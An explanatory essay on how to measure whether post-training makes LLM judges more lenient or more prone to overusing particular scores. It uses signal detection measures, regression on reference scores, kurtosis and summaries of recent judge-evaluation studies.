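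Munjal and colleagues tested problem solving, not grading, and a judge doesn't normally get 20 attempts at a grade. But researchers running a grading experiment also have to choose examples, sampling settings, an output format and a way to extract answers. If they choose differently for the two checkpoints, they could find a large difference in leniency that has little to do with post-training.

### Why one rubric is not enough

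Even with the same format and readout for both models, the result can depend on the rubric, the written rules for grading. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 judge designs that differed in rubric, model and amount of reasoning. Each design graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the verified correct answer in the prompt.

Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, not the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A judge that makes one error in 600 verdicts therefore has a leniency rate of 100% if that error is a wrong acceptance.

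The long prompt, with its detailed rules and worked examples, cut leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, but total errors rose from 406 to 475. Wrong acceptances fell by about a quarter, from about 330 to 249, while wrong rejections tripled, from about 76 to 226.

Some of the extra rejections may come from judges following the long prompt's rules, which were to fail a response for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible, and to check the reasoning as well as the result. A judge that did this would reject a right answer with faulty reasoning, and the experiment might count that rejection as an error.

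The range of 0–100% between models comes from the 124 near-agreement items, where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, agreed. It rests on only 5 errors for GPT-5.5 and 27 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The majority verdict served as the right answer for these items, so an "error" was a verdict that differed from that of most other judges. The range shows that the models' mistakes went in opposite directions, but it doesn't mean that Gemini accepted every wrong answer.

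Across all 600 items, the longer prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency from 82.6% to 28.9% but barely changed Gemini's, which went from 97.4% to 96.8%. Reducing the amount of reasoning lowered average leniency only slightly, from 69.2% at the default setting to 66.9% at the low setting.

If post-trained models differ this much in how they respond to a rubric, a base model and the assistant trained from it may well differ too. A model that can follow a strict rubric will look strict when it gets one, so experimenters must test it under several rubrics. Suppose a base model accepts 40% of wrong answers under any rubric, while the post-trained model accepts 50% under a minimal rubric and 25% under a strict one. An experimenter who used only the minimal rubric would conclude that post-training made the judge more lenient, and one who used only the strict rubric would conclude the opposite.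 Using both would show that post-training made the judge more responsive to the rubric.

The rating scale needs the same treatment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges rate how toxic sentences were, and changing only the scale shifted a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Most of the shift came from using a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Liu and colleagues found no single score range that worked best across judges and datasets, so a range that suits the assistant may not suit its base model.

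## Telling leniency apart from inability to grade

A judge that can't tell good outputs from bad ones still gives grades. Those grades depend on the wording of the prompt, the examples in it, and the words or digits the model tends to produce, so their average doesn't reflect any standard. Such a judge looks lenient if it defaults to "correct" and strict if it defaults to "incorrect".

A model that is poor at telling good answers from bad ones can still say yes at almost any rate. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether a tool was a wise choice in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Twelve of the models were poor at telling wise choices from unwise ones, and their rates of answering yes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

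A base judge is more likely to be in this position than the assistant trained from it. The acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't distinguish leniency from inability to grade either, because a judge may detect a mistake and still pass the answer, or it may miss the mistake.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates leniency from inability to grade. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some evidence that the answer is right, and that the judge accepts every answer whose evidence is above a threshold. Right answers give more evidence on average, but some wrong answers give more than some right ones. When this overlap is large, the judge makes mistakes because it cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. It can also make mistakes because its threshold is too low, which makes it lenient, or too high, which makes it harsh.

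Psychologists first applied signal detection theory to perception, but it also helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. A president of the Radiological Society of North America observed these disagreements in 1949, according to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). They arose partly because radiologists had different thresholds for calling an image positive.

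The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on the judge's internal scale, in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is how far the judge's threshold for accepting an answer is from the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the judge leans toward accepting answers and positive when it leans toward rejecting them.

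Suppose a base judge and its post-trained successor grade the same 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| | Base judge | Post-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 30 |
| d' | 0.253 − 0 = 0.25 | 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17 |
| c | −(0.253 + 0)/2 = −0.13 | −(1.645 − 0.524)/2 = −0.56 |

The post-trained judge accepts fewer wrong answers than the base judge despite its more lenient criterion, because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the base judge's criterion of −0.13, it would have accepted 89 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Its more lenient criterion led it to accept 6 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones.

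The criterion can also move without much change in discrimination. Dong and colleagues shifted it by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. On a test of when to call a tool, this raised Mistral-24B's call rate from 37% to 55% and moved the criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, improved discrimination as well as moving the criterion. Post-training includes a lot of training on good answers, so it could plausibly change both.

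### Which measure answers which question

| Practical question | Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many wrong answers will get through? | F | 50% | 30% |
| How many right answers will be lost? | 1 − H | 40% | 5% |
| Can the judge tell right from wrong? | d' | 0.25 | 2.17 |
| Does the judge lean toward accepting? | c | −0.13 | −0.56 |
| Which way do its mistakes run? | Wrong acceptances as a share of errors | 56% | 86% |
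| How far can a user trust a "correct"? | Right answers as a share of acceptances | 55% | 76% |

F is the measure to use for keeping wrong answers out of a dataset, and by that measure the post-trained judge is the better choice here, even though its criterion is more lenient. Finding out what post-training did requires both d' and c.

The last two measures depend on how many of the answers are right. If only 20 in 100 were right, the post-trained judge would accept 19 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so its "correct" verdicts would be right 44% of the time instead of 76%. The share of errors that are wrong acceptances, which *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* calls leniency, would rise from 86% to 96%.

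Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use a simpler model. They assume that a judge gives the right verdict with one probability and, when it doesn't, says "correct" with a second probability, which they call its leniency bias. They estimated both from grades on answers to trivia questions. The first probability was similar for Mistral 7B (0.70) and JudgeLM 7B (0.68), but leniency bias was 0.87 for Mistral and 0.19 for JudgeLM. Under this model, Mistral would pass about 26% of wrong answers and JudgeLM about 6%. In the invented case, leniency bias would be 0.56 for the base judge and 0.86 for the post-trained judge, so the post-trained judge is more lenient by this measure as well as by c. Thakur and colleagues tested no base model as a judge.

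### When the base judge can barely discriminate

The ranking of the two judges' criteria depends on the unit, because c measures the threshold in units of each judge's own noise. Dividing c by d' measures it relative to the distance between right and wrong answers, and this reverses the ranking. The base judge's c/d' is −0.50, which puts its threshold at the average wrong answer. The post-trained judge's is −0.26, which puts its threshold about a quarter of the way from the average wrong answer to the average right answer.

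Dong and colleagues fit a threshold that behaves much like c/d', so the choice between c and c/d' affects published results as well as invented examples. For a weak base judge, c/d' is too unstable to be much use, and it is undefined when d' = 0. If the base judge had accepted 58 wrong answers instead of 50, c would have moved from −0.13 to −0.23, but c/d' would have moved from −0.50 to about −4.4.

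Dong and colleagues therefore estimate a criterion only for models whose answers respond enough to the evidence. A grading study can do the same by setting a minimum d' before looking at the results. It should report a base judge below that minimum as unable to grade, not as lenient or strict. If the judge meets the minimum but c and c/d' rank the checkpoints' leniency differently, the data don't support a simple claim about which checkpoint is more lenient.

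A judge's criterion, c, also includes any preference for a particular answer word, which reversing the question can reveal. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question, they found that a preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution in 4 of 16 models. The other 12 were cautious even without that preference.

The same comparison works for grading. Suppose a judge has a c of −0.6 when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct, and +0.2 when the prompt asks whether it contains a mistake, with "no" counted as acceptance. The average of the two, −0.2, is the judge's lean toward accepting. Half the difference, 0.4, is its preference for saying yes.

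### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that the evidence for right answers and for wrong answers follows normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts can't test this assumption. If it fails, d' changes when only the threshold moves. Suppose wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1, and right answers average 2 units higher with a standard deviation of 1/0.6. The formula gives a d' of 1.4 with a threshold 0.5 units above the average wrong answer and 1.8 with a threshold 1.5 units above it, though the judge is no better at telling the answers apart.

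Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how much probability models gave to their own right and wrong answers to factual questions, and found unequal spreads in both base and instruct models. The estimated ratio of the spreads, which would be 1 if they were equal, was roughly 0.8 for the Llama-3-8B base model and 0.6 for two instruct models. If the same is true of grading, the formulas distort the post-trained judge's figures more than the base judge's.

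Cacioli also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. At a temperature of 1.0, the two versions discriminated about equally well (1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the instruct model, on a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads), but the instruct model's criterion was more lenient by 0.48. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mostly changes how a model responds, not how well it discriminates.

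Other results in the same study make that reading doubtful. At a temperature of 0.1, the base model's discrimination was 1.03 and the instruct model's was 1.43. When both models chose among four given answers to the same 2,000 questions, the base model was right 80.4% of the time and the instruct model 97.5%. The multiple-choice format may have favoured the instruct model, but it was clearly better at that task. The main experiment also had each model assess its own answers, so the two weren't judging identical outputs.

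An experimenter can avoid the assumption about spreads by recording the probability of "correct" for every answer and plotting H against F at every possible cut-off. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This area measures only discrimination, so the experimenter still needs the judge's actual verdicts to find its threshold.

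The criterion c also depends on which wrong answers are in the set, because they help determine the midpoint from which c is measured. Suppose the evidence for correctness averages 2 for right answers, 0 for subtle mistakes and −2 for obvious mistakes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge accepts anything above 0.5. With the same threshold, the judge looks lenient if the wrong answers are subtle mistakes (c = −0.5) and strict if they are obvious ones (c = +0.5).

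Real judges reject some kinds of mistakes far more often than others. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague to count as correct. A value of c from one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another.

z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so d' and c have no finite value if a judge accepts every right answer. The usual correction adds half a verdict to each of the four counts (right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected), which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) tested this correction in simulations and found that it always made d' too low on average. The bias was largest for observers who said yes to nearly everything, so a very lenient judge can seem worse at grading than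 it is.

### The same problem with scores

For numerical scores, the simplest measure of inflation is the mean signed error, the average of the judge's score minus the reference score. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so an inaccurate judge can still have a value near zero. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the sentiment program TextBlob, which works from word lists and rules, had a mean signed error of 0.02 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The language model judges were off by an average of 0.07 points on this measure but made smaller errors on individual sentences.

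The mean signed error also depends on the outputs, as it did for the judge that picked scores at random. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 9, a base judge averages 4.5 and a post-trained judge averages 8, whatever they grade. Both grade one set of outputs with a true mean of 5 and another with a true mean of 7.5.

| | Error on the set with true mean 5 | Error on the set with true mean 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
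| Base judge, always averaging 4.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Post-trained judge, always averaging 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 |

Post-training raised the default score by 3.5 points. The average score didn't vary with quality either before or after post-training, so the data don't show a change in standards. An experimenter who used only the weaker set would mistakenly conclude that post-training had turned a nearly accurate judge into one that inflates scores by 3 points, while one who used only the stronger set would think it had corrected a harsh judge.

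A regression on the reference scores exposes the problem. It fits the line

judge's score = a + b × reference score,

where b is the slope and a is the intercept. An accurate judge has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Across the two sets, both invented judges have a slope of 0, with intercepts of 4.5 and 8. The mean signed error is a + (b − 1) × the mean reference score, so it stays the same from set to set only when the slope is 1.

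Suppose judge P gives 4 plus half the reference score, while judge Q gives the reference score plus 1.5. On outputs with a true mean of 5, both average 6.5 and look equally inflated. On outputs with a true mean of 2, P's average is 3 points too high, while Q's is still 1.5 too high. Q is a competent but lenient grader, whereas P's main fault is that its scores change too little with quality.

The intercept can mislead if no output in the set deserves a score near 0, because it then describes outputs that nobody graded. Reporting the scores that the line predicts for a poor output and a good one is clearer. For reference scores of 2 and 7, the predicted scores are 5 and 7.5 for P, and 3.5 and 8.5 for Q. Q also can't add 1.5 points to an output that already deserves an 8 or 9, which lowers its measured slope. Errors in the reference scores lower the slope too, even for a perfect judge.

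The slope should be calculated from individual outputs as well as from set averages, since a judge might notice that one set is better than another without being able to rank the outputs within either. The concentration of scores should be measured separately, for example by kurtosis, because neither the slope nor the mean signed error shows how often a judge repeats the same score.

Reliability statistics are a poor substitute for reference scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free reference verdicts. In simulations at the judge's measured error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends also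 computing any such statistic on the reference verdicts, to see what value a perfect judge would get.

With many judges, one statistical model can estimate both the quality of each output and the severity of each judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for 17 open-weight language models and a group of human raters who scored the same 1,600 summaries. The standard form of the statistical model assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality. A base model that scores almost at random would violate that assumption, so its severity estimate would mean little.

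### Outputs of known and varied quality

Both worked cases need outputs that range from bad to good and whose quality the experimenter knows. Zhu built answers that included some checklist points and left out others, often replacing the missing points with plausible sentences about something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and withheld it for only 0.1% of the points that were present. The reference verdicts contain no error, so generous human raters can't explain that imbalance.

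Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built a ladder of answers, each meeting one more requirement than the one below it. When two answers differed by a single requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better one 61% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model picked it every time. When they differed by five requirements, both models were always right. A ladder like this shows how large a difference in quality must be for a base judge to detect it, which a set of only good and terrible outputs can't show.

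Including outputs of varied quality rules out the error in the score example, where the result depended on a single set. But a judge may still treat natural mistakes differently from constructed ones. Thakur and colleagues' results on vague answers suggest that this matters, so the set should also include real outputs that people have graded carefully.

### Items that both judges can solve

A judge may accept a wrong sum because it can't do the sum. To rule this out, the experimenter can have both checkpoints answer every question and keep only the questions that both get right. If the post-trained judge still accepts more wrong answers to those questions, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of subject knowledge. The base judge may still be bad at turning what it knows into a verdict, so the experimenter needs d' here too.

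Selecting questions that the base model can solve also changes what the experiment measures, because those questions are mostly easy and wrong answers to them tend to be easy to spot. Both judges might reject nearly all of these wrong answers. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models tend to judge positively when in doubt, so leniency may appear mainly on the hard questions that the selection excludes. Finding no leniency on easy questions therefore doesn't rule it out on hard ones.

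Lucky guesses are another problem. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 47 right, more than a third of them by luck. When it grades outputs for those lucky questions, it won't know the correct answer. Requiring several correct attempts, with the options in a different order each time, removes most of these questions. The experimenter should also report the results for the excluded questions, to show how much the findings depend on the selection.

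Studies of deference face a similar problem, which they can address by comparing models on questions where each favoured its own answer about equally strongly before anyone suggested another.

### Worked examples and shuffled outputs

Giving both judges the same graded examples tests whether the base judge failed only because it didn't understand the request. If eight examples raise its d' from 0.25 to 1.5, most of its apparent inability to grade came from the prompt format. If its d' stays near zero, the format is a less likely reason, though a better prompt might still help.

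The examples can also move the criterion, as other parts of a prompt do. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) analysed discriminability (d') and criterion (c) separately for 13 models. After setting aside the other factor in the analysis, system prompt type explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% in d'. The pattern was similar on a matched set of 28 items. This is another reason to compare the checkpoints under several prompts.

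Shuffling the outputs gives a baseline for testing whether a judge uses their content. The experimenter pairs each question with an answer to a different question and removes any pair that happens to be right. The answers have the same lengths and style as before but no longer fit the questions. If the base judge accepts 55% of the original answers and 53% of the shuffled ones, its acceptance rate is almost entirely a default that doesn't depend on whether the answer fits the question. If the post-trained judge's rate falls from 62% to 4%, it is clearly using the content.

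This test is easy because an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than an arithmetic slip, but some judges still do poorly on similar tests. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every question, and Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of these answers correct, although it agreed with people fairly well on real answers.

For pairwise choices, a pair of identical answers is a cleaner baseline, since neither can be better. Usami and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 102 such pairs under each of two prompts, one neutral and one stricter, and it called every pair a tie. When one answer was better, the model picked it 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and 59% with the stricter one. The duplicate test can rule out invented preferences, but a judge that declares too many ties will pass it even if it often misses the better answer.

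### Intervals over items and over lineages

In the verdict example, assuming the 200 answers are independent, a 95% interval for the base judge's d' runs from about −0.10 to 0.60. This includes zero, so the base judge may have been guessing on every answer. The difference in c between the two judges is 0.43, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.73, so 200 answers give only a rough estimate of how far the criterion moved.

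A judge that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake on every answer to it, so its verdicts on those answers aren't independent. Zhu therefore resampled whole questions instead of single verdicts. The resulting interval for the 10.4% rate of crediting missing points was 5.5% to 15.5%, more than twice as wide as it would be if every verdict were treated as independent. In a comparison of checkpoints, each resample should include both judges' grades for the chosen questions.

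A non-significant difference in d' is not enough to show that post-training changed only the criterion. Usami and colleagues require an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance what range of differences counts as negligible and then shows that the interval for the difference lies within it.

Grading more items makes the result for one lineage more precise, but showing what post-training does in general requires more lineages, because each counts as one observation. If post-training made the criterion more lenient in all five lineages tested, the result would still miss the usual 5% standard, since five coin tosses all land the same way 1 time in 16. Six out of six would meet it, at 1 in 32. Both figures assume that the lineages are independent, but many developers train on outputs from the same few models.

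Researchers can also check whether weak judges are responsible for a result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which studies how a label showing who wrote a text affects its score, repeated one analysis without the two judges that discriminated worst. The label still raised scores by 0.47 points on average. Researchers comparing checkpoints can similarly drop every lineage whose base model can't grade. The remaining result is easier to interpret, but it applies only to lineages with unusually capable base models, which may be the ones that were trained on the most instruction data before post-training.

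## Numerical scores before and after post-training

Sato and colleagues made the most direct comparison of base and post-trained judges on numerical scores. They had four base models and their post-trained versions grade the same texts, and concluded that post-training makes judges overuse particular scores. The post-trained judges clearly did this on some datasets. The evidence that post-training was the cause is weaker, because a base judge that scored at random would also have seemed not to overuse any score.

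### What the study did

The four model pairs were Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B v0.1, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, each with its instruct version. The models graded translations in seven language pairs (1,000 translations each), grammar corrections in one English and two Japanese datasets (about 3,400 to 3,800 corrections each), and the difficulty of words in nine languages (445 to 600 words each). People had already scored every item, and the researchers rescaled those scores to the models' 0-to-9 scale.

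The researchers prompted for a number only and gave no worked examples. For each item, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, dropped any that weren't numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale, and averaged the results.

They then calculated two statistics for each judge and dataset. One is the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human scores, which is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The other is the excess kurtosis of the judge's scores,

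excess kurtosis = average of [(score − mean) / standard deviation]⁴ − 3.

A normal curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, which gives distant scores a very large weight, so a sharp peak with a few distant scores produces a high value. Sato and colleagues read a high value as a strong preference for particular numbers.

| Task | Judge | Kurtosis of human scores | Judge's kurtosis, base → post-trained | r, base → post-trained |
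|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Gemma | 1.48 | 0.27 → 128.17 | 0.33 → 0.08 |
| English–German translation | Mistral | 1.48 | 0.41 → 52.92 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| English–German translation | Llama | 1.48 | 2.53 → 21.05 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| Nepali–English translation | Mistral | 0.97 | 0.58 → −0.19 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| Romanian–English translation | Llama | −0.16 | 0.56 → −1.45 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
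| Romanian–English translation | Qwen | −0.16 | 0.10 → −0.84 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| English grammar correction | Gemma | −0.47 | 0.32 → 1.03 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| English grammar correction | Llama | −0.47 | 2.23 → 3.51 | 0.32 → 0.18 |
| Japanese grammar correction (TECJL) | Llama | 0.40 | 8.01 → 9.10 | 0.30 → 0.21 |
| Italian word difficulty | Mistral | 0.29 | 0.31 → 7.29 | 0.09 → 0.22 |

Plots show the post-trained judges' scores bunched heavily around 8. The human scores are distributed differently in each dataset, but the post-trained judges' scores have much the same distribution in many of them.

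The kurtosis figures are less uniform than the plots suggest. Kurtosis rose in 57 of the 76 comparisons, including all 12 for grammar correction and 30 of the 36 for word difficulty, but only 15 of the 28 for translation. In translation, it rose in seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen.

The study gives two values for Qwen's one rise, on English–German. The main table lists 21.05, the same as Llama's, while the tables of remedies list 4.21. The 21.05 looks like a copying error, but both values are well above the base model's 0.53.

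Post-training usually improved the models' agreement with the human scores, even though many of them bunched their scores more. The correlation rose in 65 of the 76 comparisons, fell in nine and didn't change in two. Gemma accounted for all four falls in translation, and Llama's correlation fell on all three grammar datasets.

### What kurtosis leaves out

Kurtosis doesn't measure how generous a judge is. If a judge gives an 8 to 992 of 1,000 translations and a 2 to the other eight, its scores have a kurtosis of 120, close to Gemma's on English–German. A judge that gives a 1 to 992 translations and a 7 to the other eight has the same kurtosis, though it is nearly as harsh as possible. In the word-difficulty task, a high score indicates a hard word rather than approval.

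The plots suggest some score inflation on datasets where people gave lower marks, but measuring it requires the signed error, which neither kurtosis nor r provides.

Scores can also be concentrated when kurtosis is low, so a fall in kurtosis doesn't prove that a judge uses more of the scale. A judge that uses only two scores, equally often, has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Llama's −1.45 on Romanian–English is below the −1.2 of a flat distribution, which suggests that its scores form two clusters.

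### What random scores would look like

If a base judge ignored the translation and picked digits from 0 to 9 uniformly at random, its individual scores would have an excess kurtosis of −1.22. Averaging ten independent digits divides this by ten, to about −0.12, because averages of independent numbers approach a normal curve. The base judge's kurtosis was between −1 and 1 in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, so most of these values are close to what random scoring would give.

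Dropping unusable samples could push the kurtosis produced by noise above zero. If half the items have ten usable digits and the other half only two, the averages for the second half are much more spread out, and the kurtosis of the whole set is about 0.48. On English–German, the base Gemma, Mistral and Qwen judges had kurtosis values of 0.27, 0.41 and 0.53.

Averaging can also hide a favourite score. For example, a base judge might answer 8 on 60% of samples and pick a random digit from 0 to 9 on the rest, regardless of the item. About 64% of its individual answers would be 8, but its ten-sample averages would form a nearly normal curve around 6.6, with an excess kurtosis of 0.07. A post-trained judge that answers 8 every time would keep its peak after averaging. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from how consistently each model repeats its favourite score, rather than from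 whether it has one.

Noise is a good explanation for base Mistral's results, since the model's correlation with the human scores was between −0.01 and 0.03 on the three grammar datasets and 0.04 on English–Chinese. But base Qwen wasn't scoring at random, since its correlation on Romanian–English was 0.74.

Qwen is therefore a fairer test of what post-training adds. Its base version had or tied for the highest correlation in all seven language pairs, and its kurtosis fell after post-training in six of them. Its kurtosis rose modestly on the grammar datasets, for example from 0.59 to 3.27 on one of the Japanese sets. Gemma and Mistral had the largest rises. This fits the researchers' concession that weak instruction-following may explain the varied scores of their base models, though Qwen's grammar results suggest it isn't the whole explanation.

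A better measure would be the share of individual samples with the most common score, counted before averaging. Sato and colleagues use a similar measure to find which texts lead judges to repeat one score. On English–German, three of the four judges repeated the most common score more often for fluent texts, with correlations of up to 0.31. Sato and colleagues treat this as a stronger bias on fluent text, but if the most common score is 8, fluent translations may simply deserve it more often.

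### A second comparison, with concentrated base scores

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, also had base and instruct models score the same items. They wanted to know how well a set of written criteria predicts human choices, such as which papers pass peer review, which public comments on proposed rules get a response, and which stories readers vote for. To check whether post-training affected the answer, they had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B apply the 24 strongest criteria for each task.

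When the models wrote out their scores, both versions of Llama concentrated them on one or two values. The base model used only 0 and 10. The instruct model gave its most common score on 95% of calls for stories, 82% for papers and 67% for public comments. If the base model used its two scores about equally often, its kurtosis would indicate no bias despite this concentration.

When the researchers calculated Gemma's expected scores from the probabilities, the base model's scores varied. To check whether this variation was meaningful, they added texts made by shuffling the words of real ones. The base model scored a real text above a shuffled one 75% of the time for papers, 63% for stories and 47% for public comments. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers required 80%. The instruct model reached at least 81% on all three. The variation in base Gemma's scores was therefore partly noise,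 and the same may be true of Sato and colleagues' base judges.

The instruct Llama's concentrated scores still carried some information. For public comments, the area under the curve for predicting a response was 0.545 with the base model's scores and 0.677 with the instruct model's, where 0.5 is guessing. For stories, where the instruct model gave the same value on 95% of calls, the area was 0.558 with the base model's scores and 0.543 with the instruct model's. Spangher and colleagues decline to attribute any of these differences to post-training. They argue that post-training turns models of these sizes from ones that can't apply a rubric into ones that can, and that this change can't be separated from its other effects.

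### Post-trained judges bunch in different places

Post-training doesn't always lead to scores near the top. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), post-trained models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which led to ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher than the other in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Other judges' ratings cluster in the middle, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided the ends of the scale.

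As with leniency, post-training alone doesn't determine where scores cluster. That must also depend on the particular training data, prompt or task.

### Loss of varied output as the cause

Sato and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. Earlier work had found that post-training makes a model's text less varied, and they propose that the same change also leads the model to overuse certain scores. Two 2026 studies trace this loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B, but neither tested grading.

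Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 answers to each of 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random butterfly" and counted the prompts on which one answer made up more than 65% of the answers.

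| Checkpoint | Variety in meaning left, Think path | Variety in meaning left, Instruct path | Random-choice prompts with one dominant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 17.8% |
| After SFT | 38% | 62% | 35.8% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% | 46.2% |
| After RL | 38% | 34% | 51.5% |

In all three columns, the largest change occurs during supervised training rather than preference training. In the Instruct path, DPO removes another 23 points of variety. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. If score concentration has the same cause, imitating a narrow set of example responses probably contributes more to it than learning which responses people like.

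Karouzos and colleagues, however, measured variety among repeated answers to one prompt. Less variety of this kind explains why a model gives the same translation an 8 ten times, but not why it gives nearly every translation an 8. A perfect judge would also give a translation the same score every time, but its scores would still vary from one translation to the next.

Losing some of this variety was also an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, most of the drop disappeared on a set of programming tasks, so much of it came from the models making fewer distinct mistakes. On a set of prompts with checkable constraints, 83.4% of the drop remained. Similarly, a judge's scores become less varied but more useful when it stops giving random ones.

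Vo and colleagues' test is closer to the problem, because no number is a better answer than another when a model picks at random. After SFT, Olmo answered 42 on 73% of samples when asked for a random number. But when the researchers framed the request as an everyday situation, such as choosing a raffle ticket, 42 made up only 13% of answers and the most common one was 3. Across all prompts, most of the concentration that post-training added did not survive rewording. The share of prompts with a dominant answer that did survive rose only from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the final one. If a judge's most common score is equally fragile, it could change with the wording of the grading prompt.

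Some of the rise after SFT may come from the prompt, because Vo and colleagues prompted the base model in a plain question-and-answer format. The SFT step also probably covers two rounds of supervised training, since the SFT data they name belong to the Instruct path.

### Remedies and what they do to accuracy

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-trained judges, using the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections.

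One was a higher temperature. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.96 and gives 7 and 9 a probability of 0.02 each, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers the probability of 8 to about 0.91. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, most of all for the judges with the strongest habit. But of the four temperatures tested, from 0.4 to 1.3, each judge's default gave the best correlation (1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others). The extra variation didn't depend on the quality of the translation, so there was no reason for it to improve the correlation.

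Calibrating the distribution uses human scores from other data. It weights each sampled score by how often people give that score divided by how often the judge does, and takes the weighted average. If the judge gives an 8 three times as often as people do, each sampled 8 gets a weight of one third. When all ten samples are 8, the weighted average is still 8, so the method can't help.

On English–German, calibration lowered the kurtosis of every judge. Mistral's fell from 52.92 to 3.39, but its correlation with the human scores also fell, from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's kurtosis fell from 21.05 to 11.89 and its correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38.

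The remaining remedy is to ask for scores on a different scale. The table gives the kurtosis and correlation for English grammar correction, with calibration applied to the 0–9 scale.

| Post-trained judge | 0–9 scale | 0–9, calibrated | 1–5 scale | 1–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.03; r = 0.43 | 2.09; r = 0.43 | −0.58; r = 0.45 | 5.38; r = 0.44 |
| Mistral | 8.49; r = 0.25 | 0.11; r = 0.30 | 1.95; r = 0.33 | 12.09; r = 0.33 |
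| Llama | 3.51; r = 0.18 | 0.99; r = 0.02 | 0.73; r = 0.25 | 2.24; r = 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.20; r = 0.37 | 8.16; r = 0.35 | 2.13; r = 0.35 | 4.63; r = 0.30 |

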